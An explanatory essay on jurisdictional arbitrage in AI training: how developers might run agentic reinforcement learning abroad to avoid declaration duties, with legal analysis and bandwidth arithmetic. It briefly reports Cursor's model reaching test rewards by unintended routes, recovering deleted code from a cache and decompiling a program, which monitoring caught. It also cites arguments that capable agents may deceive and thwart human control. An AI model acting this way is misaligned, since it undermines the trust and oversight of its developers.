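# Jurisdictional arbitrage in where AI training stages are run

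## Training stages, training declarations and the reach of national law

Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing where to carry out an activity so that a stricter country's rule does not apply, while still benefiting from that country's market, capital or staff. An AI developer could do this with a single stage of training by running it in a country that does not require it to be reported, then selling or using the finished model elsewhere. The stage at issue is agentic training, reinforcement learning that teaches a model to act on its own over many steps. Some researchers and campaigners want developers to declare this training to a public authority. Whether a developer could avoid such a duty by going abroad depends partly on how companies build models and partly on how far a country's law applies outside its borders.

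### How developers build a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training means adjusting them. Developers do this in stages, each starting from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights from the previous stage. Because a checkpoint is a file, the next stage can happen at another time, in another building or at another company. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

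Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good replies to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of copying examples, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training", though some now insert a middle stage.

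The order and proportions of training stages vary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents six models in unusual detail. The team pretrained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens, then used another 1.9 trillion for "mid-training" on more carefully chosen data, which already included recordings of AI agents at work. Next, it applied reinforcement learning to separate copies of the model for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The team merged the copies into one in a few minutes, then did a last round of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days of running time and fine-tuning 8.6, while pretraining used most of the computing power.

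A short training stage can still matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

### What makes reinforcement learning agentic

In much reinforcement learning, the model gives a single answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, and a program checks it. Agentic training puts the model in a situation that changes as the model acts. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, describes a loop in which the model takes an action, receives feedback from the environment and uses it to choose the next action. The reward may depend on the final outcome or on steps along the way. Researchers have used the method for tasks including web browsing, software engineering and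 online shopping. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, adds that the model usually sees only part of its environment, so it has to plan and remember across the whole sequence of actions.

Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, describes one such task in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. An agent first deletes one feature from a working codebase that has a large set of automatic tests, keeping the rest functional. The model in training must then rebuild the feature. It can read and edit files, run commands, look at the errors and try again. When it stops, the tests run, and their result is the reward.

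One complete attempt of this kind is called a rollout. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers Cursor's preceding model, represents a rollout on a task *x* as a series of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ, each of which returns a response *y*. The model draws action *aᵢ* from a probability distribution π_θ(*aᵢ* | *x*, *a*₁, *y*₁, …, *aᵢ*₋₁, *yᵢ*₋₁), where θ stands for the weights, so each step depends on the task and on everything the model has done and seen so far. Cursor runs a group of rollouts on the same task, scores them and adjusts θ toward the better ones. If two of eight rollouts pass the tests and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the update raises the probability of the successful rollouts with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of the failures with a weight of 0.25.

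The reward specifies the goal but not the method, and models sometimes use methods that nobody intended. In one rollout, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools and says training at this scale demands increasing care.

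Cursor built both models on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released, so it did not do the original pretraining itself. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that Cursor had added further pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning, and that it used the model through the hosted platform of a third company, Fireworks AI. The newsletter Handy AI, in *Model Drop* (2026), attributes 85 percent of the total compute behind Composer 2.5 to Cursor's own later training. Companies in two countries thus already divide the training stages of one product for ordinary commercial reasons.

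### What a training declaration would contain

A training declaration is a report to an authority on what training a developer plans to run or has run, and by what method. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed template. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. The treaty would require states to report every training run above 10²² operations to an international body before the run starts. The report would include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list.

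That threshold is low enough that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach it in around a week. The treaty would ban all training above 10²⁴ operations. It counts reinforcement learning, pretraining and fine-tuning alike as training runs, and does not single out agentic training. The training method would matter mainly because the body that keeps the approved list could leave agentic techniques off it.

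Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, comes closer to a rule about agency. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues for "Tool AI" and against systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Under the tiers in the essay's *Appendixes*, a developer would have to register with a national authority to train a model strong in two of those properties. To train a model strong in all three, the developer would first need the authority to approve a safety and security plan. Aguirre defines strong autonomy as the ability to perform many-step tasks without significant human oversight, which is what agentic training aims to produce. A model with expert-level skill across many subjects would therefore need only registration, but its developer would need an approved plan before making it autonomous as well.

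*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a more gradual plan. Companies would first notify their government of planned frontier training runs. Governments could later require a risk assessment, and eventually prior approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches.

Supporters want the information before training because they doubt that a regulator could rely on tests afterwards. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose mandatory reporting for what they call long-term planning agents. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this type has an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency. They want a ban on developing the most capable such agents. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that preventing the training of a catastrophically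 dangerous model would be far cheaper than monitoring its use afterwards, which governments would have to do even on small clusters of chips.

These arguments depend on how dangerous one expects such models to be, and declarations have drawbacks regardless. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. It is also hard to decide which training stages a declaration should cover. The Abu Dhabi team trained its model on recordings of agents during mid-training, so a duty to declare only reinforcement learning would miss part of what taught that model to act.

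Still, a rule based on training method has one practical advantage over a rule based on capability, which is that developers can supply the relevant information before training starts. Nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, and Scher and colleagues give this as their reason for falling back on a count of operations. But a developer knows in advance whether it will reward a model for completing long tasks with tools, because it has to prepare the tasks and the scoring first. A declaration of agentic training would presumably describe the tasks and scoring, along with the starting checkpoint and the planned amount of training.

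### What the law counts instead

AI laws that single out the most powerful models have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

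Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why compute was an attractive measure. Large training runs needed scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so regulators could see who was planning one, and a model's performance followed fairly predictably from the scale of its pretraining. But Caputo also notes that once developers find other ways to improve models, the threshold stops tracking what it was meant to track. That objection holds even if pretraining is not reaching its limits, as Caputo suspected it was. This suspicion looks weaker now, since Cursor announced in 2026 that it was training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. By the same rule of thumb, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model, which uses about 23.6 billion parameters for any one token, took some 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well under the European threshold,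 although the model's makers built it for agentic work. An operation also counts the same whether it was used to predict web text or to reward a model for finishing a task unaided.

No major AI law in force in December 2026 appears to require developers to declare agentic training as such. The EU's duties apply to models placed on the European market, California's depend on training compute and revenue, and New York's, which take effect in January 2027, also apply to large developers by revenue. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* covers the documents providers have to submit, which include notifications of models with systemic risk, reports of serious incidents and safety frameworks, but not notices of planned reinforcement learning. The AI Act comes closest by requiring technical documentation that describes training methods. A European regulator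 might learn of an agentic stage from that documentation, but the duty to produce it arises from placing the model on the European market.

It is harder to be sure about every other country. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover training as well as use, and its government keeps a registry of algorithms, so it is a plausible place to look for an exception. According to Caputo, though, neither the rules nor the registry is specific to agentic training.

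### Making rules and enforcing them

A compute threshold sets how large a training run must be before a law applies, but the run must also have some connection to the country that made the law. International law distinguishes a country's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. The rules can cover a good deal of conduct abroad, such as conduct by the country's own companies or conduct with effects at home. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach. But the country generally cannot enforce its rules outside its borders unless the other country consents. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927, which followed a collision between a French and a Turkish ship.

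A parliament could pass a law requiring foreign developers to declare agentic training, but its officials could not search a data centre in another country for undeclared runs or seize the servers there. They would have to rely on whatever the developer has or wants in the parliament's country, such as an office, a bank account or permission to sell, or ask the foreign government for help.

Four facts can serve as the trigger that makes a country's law apply:

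- Place: the law covers training that physically runs on the country's territory, whoever runs it.
- Market: the law covers models that a company sells or offers for use in the country, wherever it trained them.
- Nationality: the law covers the country's own companies, including what they do abroad.
- Chips: the law covers training on chips that originate in the country or depend on its technology, wherever those chips now are.

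A single rule can combine several grounds for jurisdiction. Aguirre's plan for an American pause on training runs above 10²⁷ operations would apply to companies based in the United States, companies doing business there and companies using chips manufactured there. A foreign developer working in a third country could fall under it on either of the last two grounds. The wording about chips would need care because Taiwan manufactures most AI chips, including many that American companies design. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead makes each member state responsible for training by anyone within its jurisdiction, with inspectors inside the facility. The state where training takes place can therefore enforce the rules, but only if it has joined.

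## What jurisdictional arbitrage is, and the argument that it defeats declarations

In finance, arbitrage means profiting from a difference in the price of the same thing between two markets. Regulatory arbitrage applies this idea to law. According to *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019), it exploits the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. A company that can do the same thing under a lighter rule saves the cost of complying with the heavier one.

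Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, follows the legal scholar Annelise Riles in separating jurisdictional from categorical arbitrage. Categorical arbitrage means fitting an activity into a more lightly regulated legal category. According to Tech Policy Press' *Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain*, Mississippi regulators initially classed the turbines that power xAI's servers as "temporary mobile engines", which exempted them from standard permits. A developer that relabelled its agentic training as "mid-training" to avoid a declaration would also be using categorical arbitrage. Jurisdictional arbitrage means moving an activity to a place where it is more lightly regulated. Pollman's examples include the file-sharing service Kazaa, which its founders started in the Netherlands and, after litigation there, sold to a company incorporated in Vanuatu,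 a Pacific island state that had no copyright law.

Jurisdictional arbitrage of a training stage has three elements. First, a stricter country's rule would have applied if the developer had run the stage there. Second, the developer runs the stage elsewhere to avoid that rule. Third, the developer keeps using the stricter country's market, capital or staff, which distinguishes arbitrage from leaving the country.

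### Concealment, cheap power and threats to leave

Concealment, unlike arbitrage, means breaking a rule that applies. A developer that does agentic training abroad without declaring it breaks the law if its home country requires its companies to declare such training anywhere in the world, but acts legally if the rule covers only training on the country's territory. A government can therefore turn arbitrage into concealment by extending its rule to cover its companies' training abroad, but it then has to catch and punish offenders.

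Legal scholars call schemes near the line between avoidance and evasion "avoision". Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, goes against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. They list moving training out of the European Union as one possible response to the AI Act. When they wrote, they had found little documentation of companies avoiding the Act in such ways.

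A developer that trains abroad because electricity is cheaper there or chips are available sooner is not engaging in arbitrage, even though the home authority learns just as little. The choice counts as arbitrage if the developer would have trained elsewhere had that country imposed the same duty. Developers often have both kinds of motive, and outsiders can rarely separate them, so the number of data centres abroad is poor evidence of how much arbitrage occurs.

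A successful threat to leave changes the law for every company, including those that could never have moved. Wong (2025), in *State Yields on AI Laws*, reports that California's technology companies threatened to leave unless politicians backed down from restrictive AI rules. Activists said the tactic appeared to work, since some politicians weakened or dropped their proposals and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. A year earlier, Fortune (2024) described months of debate over whether SB 1047, a safety bill that Newsom also vetoed, would push AI innovation out of the state. A promise to stay can also help a company. PYMNTS reports that California's attorney general chose not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not leave the state. These reports don't prove that the companies would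 have left, and California still enacted SB 53, its transparency law for AI developers, in 2025.

Palantir, a data analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami and cited Colorado's upcoming AI law, according to PYMNTS. But moving a headquarters avoids only the rules that depend on where the headquarters is.

### A worked example

Suppose that country A requires developers to declare the agentic training of any model whose total training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. A developer based in A pretrains a model there with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. It copies the checkpoint to a data centre in country B, which has no declaration duty, and runs 6 × 10²⁵ operations of agentic training. It then sells the finished model in country C. The total is

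8 × 10²⁵ + 6 × 10²⁵ = 1.4 × 10²⁶.

Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total does, so whether the model passes depends on how A counts. The model is 20 percent below the threshold if A counts only the operations on its own territory, and 40 percent above it if A counts all the operations that went into the model, wherever they took place. Even then, the developer has to declare the agentic stage only if the duty A imposes covers training in B.

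Lowering the threshold would solve only the counting problem. At the AI Act's figure of 10²⁵, each stage would exceed the threshold on its own. But a duty confined to A's territory would still not cover the stage in B, and a declaration of the pretraining would not describe that stage.

Agentic training makes up 43 percent of the compute in this example, a much larger share than in the K2-Horizon models but about half the share that Cursor's later training made up in Composer 2.5.

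Two variants change who has power over the developer. In the first, the developer sells the model back in A, so A can make a declaration a condition of sale. The developer might try to avoid this by selling through another company. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* warns that companies can exploit permissive jurisdictions while reaching restrictive ones through intermediaries. In the second, the developer never sells the model and only uses it for its own work, such as writing software, so there is no sale for any country to put conditions on. A would have to rely on its authority over a company based there, unless its law also covered internal use.

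### The argument in five premises

The argument that arbitrage defeats declarations has five premises. If all five hold for the same developer and the same country B, A's authority never learns about the agentic stage.

| Premise | What would falsify it |
|---|---|
| Countries' duties differ. | Every country with enough chips for the stage requires an equivalent declaration. |
| The developer can move the stage. | The stage needs staff, data or chips that are available only in A, or A can stop the checkpoint from leaving. |
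| Moving costs less than declaring. | The expense, delay and political damage of training in B exceed the burden of a declaration and its consequences. |
| A's law does not follow the stage. | A's duty covers its companies' training abroad, or A makes a declaration a condition of sale, and A can punish a breach. |
| Nobody else reports the stage. | The data-centre operator, a chip supplier, an employee or B's government informs A. |

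No major AI law yet requires such a declaration, so the argument is a forecast of what would happen if A introduced one. Existing rules suggest that other countries would not all follow. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that South Korea has a framework act while Japan and Singapore rely on voluntary tools, and that these two approaches differ from each other as much as either differs from the EU's. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted broad bills with mandatory obligations.

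*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers of the most capable models should adopt and publish safety frameworks. It cites laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that share priorities with international approaches. But publishing a safety framework does not notify a regulator of a particular training run, and a developer that wants to avoid declaring a run needs only one suitable country that doesn't require it. That country would need a lot of chips. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for twelve weeks. This probably excludes most of the small states that serve as tax havens.

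The premise about cost is weaker than it looks. Gloukhovtsev, Schouten and Mattila explain in *Toward a General Theory of Regulatory Arbitrage* (2018) that arbitrage becomes attractive when the savings in regulatory costs exceed the transaction costs of moving. Other disadvantages of the second market can also cancel out the gain. The paper's main example is Finland, whose residents brought home more than 70 million litres of alcoholic drinks in 2015, mostly from short trips to Estonia, where alcohol taxes are lower.

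A declaration alone probably costs too little for a developer to move a stage abroad to avoid it. The stage in B takes about 16 million chip-hours, which would cost about $32 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Prices only 2 percent higher abroad would add $640,000. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems into compliance with the AI Act, which takes much more work than filing one report. A developer would have more reason to move if a declaration could lead to a long delay, a refusal or a leak of trade secrets. If inspectors had to approve the run first, as under the draft treaty, a few weeks' wait could matter far more than the paperwork to a developer in a close race.

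Pollman asks why companies do not use arbitrage to exploit more of the many legal gaps that exist. One reason is that laws come in bundles. A company that moves to escape one rule must also accept the new place's other laws, and may lose access to investors or skilled workers. Another reason is public disapproval. London refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly because it had used software to evade regulators in other cities, and Uber regained the licence a year later after agreeing to more oversight. Bundling is a weaker constraint on a developer that moves only one training stage, because its engineers and investors can stay in A.

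*Beyond Training* (2026) describes domestic AI regulation as binding foreign providers only when they sell into or operate within the territory. The paper is about regulating models in use, but the same limit would apply to a foreign company's training. The developer in the example, however, is based in A, and A could require companies based there to declare agentic training wherever they run it. Whether the law follows a stage moved abroad therefore depends partly on how A drafts it.

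Courts, too, may give little weight to where the servers are. Yew and colleagues recount that Google tried to escape a claim under an Illinois biometric privacy law by arguing that its conduct happened on remote servers. The court let the case proceed because Illinois residents had taken the photographs, which were uploaded through an Illinois IP address. But agentic training in B might have no comparable link to people in A, apart from the engineers directing it.

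### How governments and companies might respond

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* (2025) treats the problem as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad. Companies can also withdraw from the market. Within one country, the game can end in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. In the worked example, the developer has in effect chosen evasion, and A has to decide whether to tolerate it.

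The authors also describe four possible global outcomes. Each would affect the route through B differently:

- Multiple local regimes: countries keep their own rules and accept some arbitrage. The stage in B stays undeclared.
- International harmonisation: countries align their rules. If B adopts an equivalent duty, the developer gains nothing by moving.
- Unilateral imposition, or the "Brussels effect": companies adopt one powerful jurisdiction's strict standard worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost too much. If A or C had that much influence and required information about training, the developer would declare the stage in B too.
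- Global fragmentation: countries insist on fully separate AI regimes, whatever the cost. Limits on moving data or models could then stop the developer from using B at all.

They expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate selectively elsewhere. They considered a harmonised regime or a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They thought President Trump's January 2025 order on AI could encourage companies to shift operations to the United States in search of lighter rules. The state laws that CSIS describes make it less clear than it was in early 2025 that companies would find lighter rules there.

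The model also explains why B might stay permissive. Countries compete for investment, and companies can play them off against one another until regulators serve business interests instead of the public, which is known as regulatory capture. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator in this way. *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets* (Ringe, 2016) observes that in finance, relocation or the threat of it can set off competition between jurisdictions. But if A, B and C all extend their laws abroad to close the gap, the developer may face three sets of duties for one training run. *AI regulation* centres on this trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation.

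In *Offshore*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) predicts that AI companies will copy offshore finance. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election disinformation. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a leased Brazilian data centre, using data from a country with weak privacy protection, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. He also points out that shipowners register vessels in Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. He argues that AI systems will be even harder to control than ships, which are enormous and easy to track.

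The comparison suits small models better than the training run in the example. Nussbaum acknowledges that the most effective systems are expensive and belong to large firms with a lot to lose, although he expects models to become smaller and more widespread. Setting up a shell company takes little more than paperwork, whereas the stage in B needs a large data centre with an operator and staff, some of whom might talk. Nussbaum looks to whistleblowers, journalists and technology companies that governments enlist to police compliance, as they already enlist banks against money laundering. He warns that these efforts may not work very well, since money laundering remains common.

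United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) similarly argues that developers might move their work if safety audits become too burdensome, but gives no example of a developer that has done so. It proposes making market access conditional on "governance passports", which are auditable records of how developers train and test their models. That could work when the developer sells in A or C, but it would not apply to a model that the developer never sells.

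### Whether companies exaggerate the threat

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the wider claim that countries must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. He argues that it holds only if a technological lead would last, oversight seriously slows development, and the security gains outweigh the new dangers. As evidence against a lasting lead, he notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a popular leaderboard fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

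The threat to relocate is part of the argument that oversight slows development. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, and has told the British government that regulatory clarity affects where companies train. Abiri replies that the choice between regulation and innovation is largely illusory. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. He also notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months in China, the country that is supposed to benefit from Western caution.

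Abiri adds that good regulation can attract money. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent, and firms that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Stronger firms may have been more likely to complete it, which could explain some of that difference. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and cites research estimating the Dodd-Frank Act's cost to American banks at more than $50 billion a year.

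This evidence is mostly about whether regulation drives away companies and investment. A developer can keep its headquarters, investors and engineers in A and still run one stage in B, and Europe's bankruptcy rules have little effect on that choice. Abiri's reply is therefore a stronger answer to threats to leave than to the arbitrage in the worked example.

The same distinction limits the argument in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. The essay argues that the president could, without new legislation, use export controls to keep a departing company's chips in the country and emergency economic powers to block transfers of its money and intellectual property. A threat to leave would then give the company little leverage. But the essay assumes that the company wants to escape American authority completely, and a developer can train one stage abroad without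 leaving. A commenter on the essay points out that a company can be based in one country and use data centres in another, and doubts that export restrictions currently cover model weights.

### The case for competition between legal systems

Some gaps between countries' laws may be worth keeping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that international coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces regulatory experimentation and can require lengthy negotiations. Nobody yet knows what a good training declaration looks like, so it could help if several countries tried different versions. *Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) describes something similar within countries, with American states leading on AI regulation and China's local governments playing a pivotal role in testing policies. Governments may also compete to regulate well. *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*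 (Smuha, 2021) argues that regulation could encourage the adoption of AI as well as reduce its risks.

Arbitrage can also expose a bad rule. Pollman notes that it may soften regulation that special interests have shaped, and cites work suggesting that it can alert legislators to unequal treatment of similar businesses. If many developers moved agentic training out of A because the declarations it required revealed their methods to competitors, A would have reason to require less information or protect it better.

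Competition between jurisdictions is less useful when the harm from a lax rule falls on other countries. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* expects a race to the bottom wherever companies can easily choose their jurisdiction. Its example is Delaware, which gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes and has lost Tesla and SpaceX to Texas since a ruling made it easier to leave. In the worked example, B would earn money from the data centre but have little reason to consider harm from the model, much of which could fall on people in A and C. Competition could still help if B required a different kind of declaration, such as a confidential one to an independent inspector, because A could then compare the results with its own. That comparison would be impossible if B required no declaration.

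## How easily an agentic training stage can be moved

The argument that arbitrage defeats declarations assumes that a developer can move the agentic stage out of country A. The developer could copy the checkpoint to country B, run the entire stage there and copy the finished weights back, which takes two file transfers. Or it could split the stage between machines in B and machines elsewhere. A split run is harder because the machines must exchange data throughout, but Cursor has trained a commercial model this way. In both cases, finding enough chips in B is a bigger obstacle than distance.

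### The parts of a run

An agentic training run has five parts, which need not be in the same building.

| Part | What it does | What it sends, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Supply the model as the previous stage left it | One full copy, at the start |
| Rollout machines | Run the model on the training tasks | A command to an environment at every action, and each finished rollout to the trainer |
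| Task environments | Simulate the computer or website on which the model acts | The result of each command, after every action |
| Graders | Score the finished rollouts | One score per rollout |
| Trainer | Calculates the update and changes the weights | New weights to the rollout machines, usually after every update |

Cursor trained Composer 2 with separate services for training, environments and inference, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Rollout machines handle inference, which means running a model to produce output. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways of sending weights, lists several other systems with a similar separation. The parts suit different hardware, since environments run mostly on ordinary processors, the trainer needs tightly linked AI chips, and rollout machines need little communication with one another.

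Most of the data goes from the trainer to the rollout machines, because the model weights sent to them are much larger than the rollouts they send back. The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up more than 60 gigabytes. Rollouts are mainly text, so 4,096 of them, at 10,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token, take up roughly 160 megabytes. Cursor's rollouts are larger than plain text because they also record which parts of the model processed each token.

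### Sending the weights

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, one copy takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

Even at 1 gigabit per second, the transfer would take under four and a half hours. For a developer that moves the entire stage, this is negligible compared with weeks of training.

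In a divided run, the trainer may have to send new weights after every update. At 27 minutes each, 1,000 updates would take more than 18 days to send to a single site. *When Shards Fly* (2026) explains that in synchronous training, the trainer and all the rollout machines stop until the slowest machine has the new weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.3 seconds over a 100-gigabit link inside a data centre but 128 seconds over a 1-gigabit link, while producing a batch of rollouts takes 45 seconds.

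Developers can get around this by training asynchronously, so that the rollout machines keep working with slightly old weights while the new ones arrive, or by sending only the weights that have changed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in very small steps, many of them too small to alter a number stored at 16 bits. Ruan and colleagues found that only about 1 to 3 percent of these numbers changed per update, and they cut the data for the 8-billion-parameter model by a factor of 79 without losing any information. The same factor would shrink 2 terabytes to about 25 gigabytes, which takes 20 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. Cursor reports that its updates for a model of this size came to a "handful of gigabytes".

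Pretraining is much harder to divide. Many copies of the model process different text at the same time and normally combine their results at every update. For a trillion-parameter model, each copy shares about 2 terabytes of results per update. If an update took ten seconds, each copy would have to send at least 1.6 terabits per second, 160 times what the 10-gigabit link can carry. This figure excludes traffic between the chips within each copy, which exchange data many times during each update. The trainer in a reinforcement learning run has similar internal traffic, so developers usually keep it in one cluster and spread out only the rollout machines.

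Pretraining across distant sites is still possible on a small scale. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect pretrained on machines around the world.

### Runs across distant sites

Prime Intellect followed this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which applied reinforcement learning to an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The company kept the trainer in a cluster it trusted and let volunteers anywhere produce the rollouts on their own chips. Validators checked samples of the volunteers' work for cheating. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. In the run with shorter answers, it then took another 22 minutes to receive enough checked rollouts for the next update round. The trainer also needed about 22 minutes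 per round, so it was rarely idle.

The drawback was that the rollouts came from weights at least two rounds old. In a preliminary test on a much smaller model, the team found that a delay of up to four rounds did not slow learning. The model's score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the extensive reinforcement learning the starting model had already received. INTELLECT-2 was not agentic, since its tasks were mathematics and programming problems with a single answer.

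In 2026, Ruan and colleagues tested their system on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions across North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Its throughput came within 9 percent of that of an ideal setup in a single data centre. *TensorHub* (2026) put the trainer in one data centre and the rollout machines in another. With a simple method, every rollout chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. When the first group of chips fetched the weights and passed them on locally, only that group waited, for 2.5 seconds.

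The most relevant case is Composer 2, because it was a commercial agentic run on a model with about a trillion parameters. The job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Fireworks AI produced the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every update, Cursor uploaded the changes to cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the weights, so the clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer. The job also continued through complete failures of the inference and environment services. Cursor does not compare the run with one at a single site, so the overhead from distance is unknown, but it was evidently low enough for a commercial product.

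Reinforcement learning is less centralised than pretraining, and its rollouts can run on chips that aren't reserved for training. The system in *ROSE* (2026) produces them in a separate cluster, on chips that are serving customers at the same time. An inspector at such a cluster would see a data centre answering requests, whether or not training was under way.

### How much of the compute is reinforcement learning

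This stage's share of compute determines how much a developer has to move. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that all developers were still spending little on the stage. The newsletter puts post-training at 80 percent of the compute for leading models a year later. That figure deserves little weight because the largest developers rarely publish such breakdowns.

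Figures for particular models are better evidence, but they vary widely. Pretraining used most of the compute for the K2-Horizon models. By contrast, Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining its base model had, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The 85 percent attributed to Cursor's own training of Composer 2.5 includes further pretraining, according to Build Fast with AI, so it is an upper limit for reinforcement learning. Cursor specialises in one kind of task and starts from another company's model, so its reinforcement learning shares are probably higher than those of a developer that builds a general model from scratch.

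Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may grow with budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of splitting fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, it was best to spend most of the compute on pretraining, because reinforcement learning accomplished little with a weak starting model. The best share for reinforcement learning rose as budgets grew. The 43 percent in the worked example is therefore plausible for a leading model, but no public measurement confirms it.

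Counting operations also understates how long reinforcement learning occupies the chips. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in pretraining but 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because producing text uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation in reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as one in pretraining. The agentic stage in the worked example would then account for 60 percent of the chip time.

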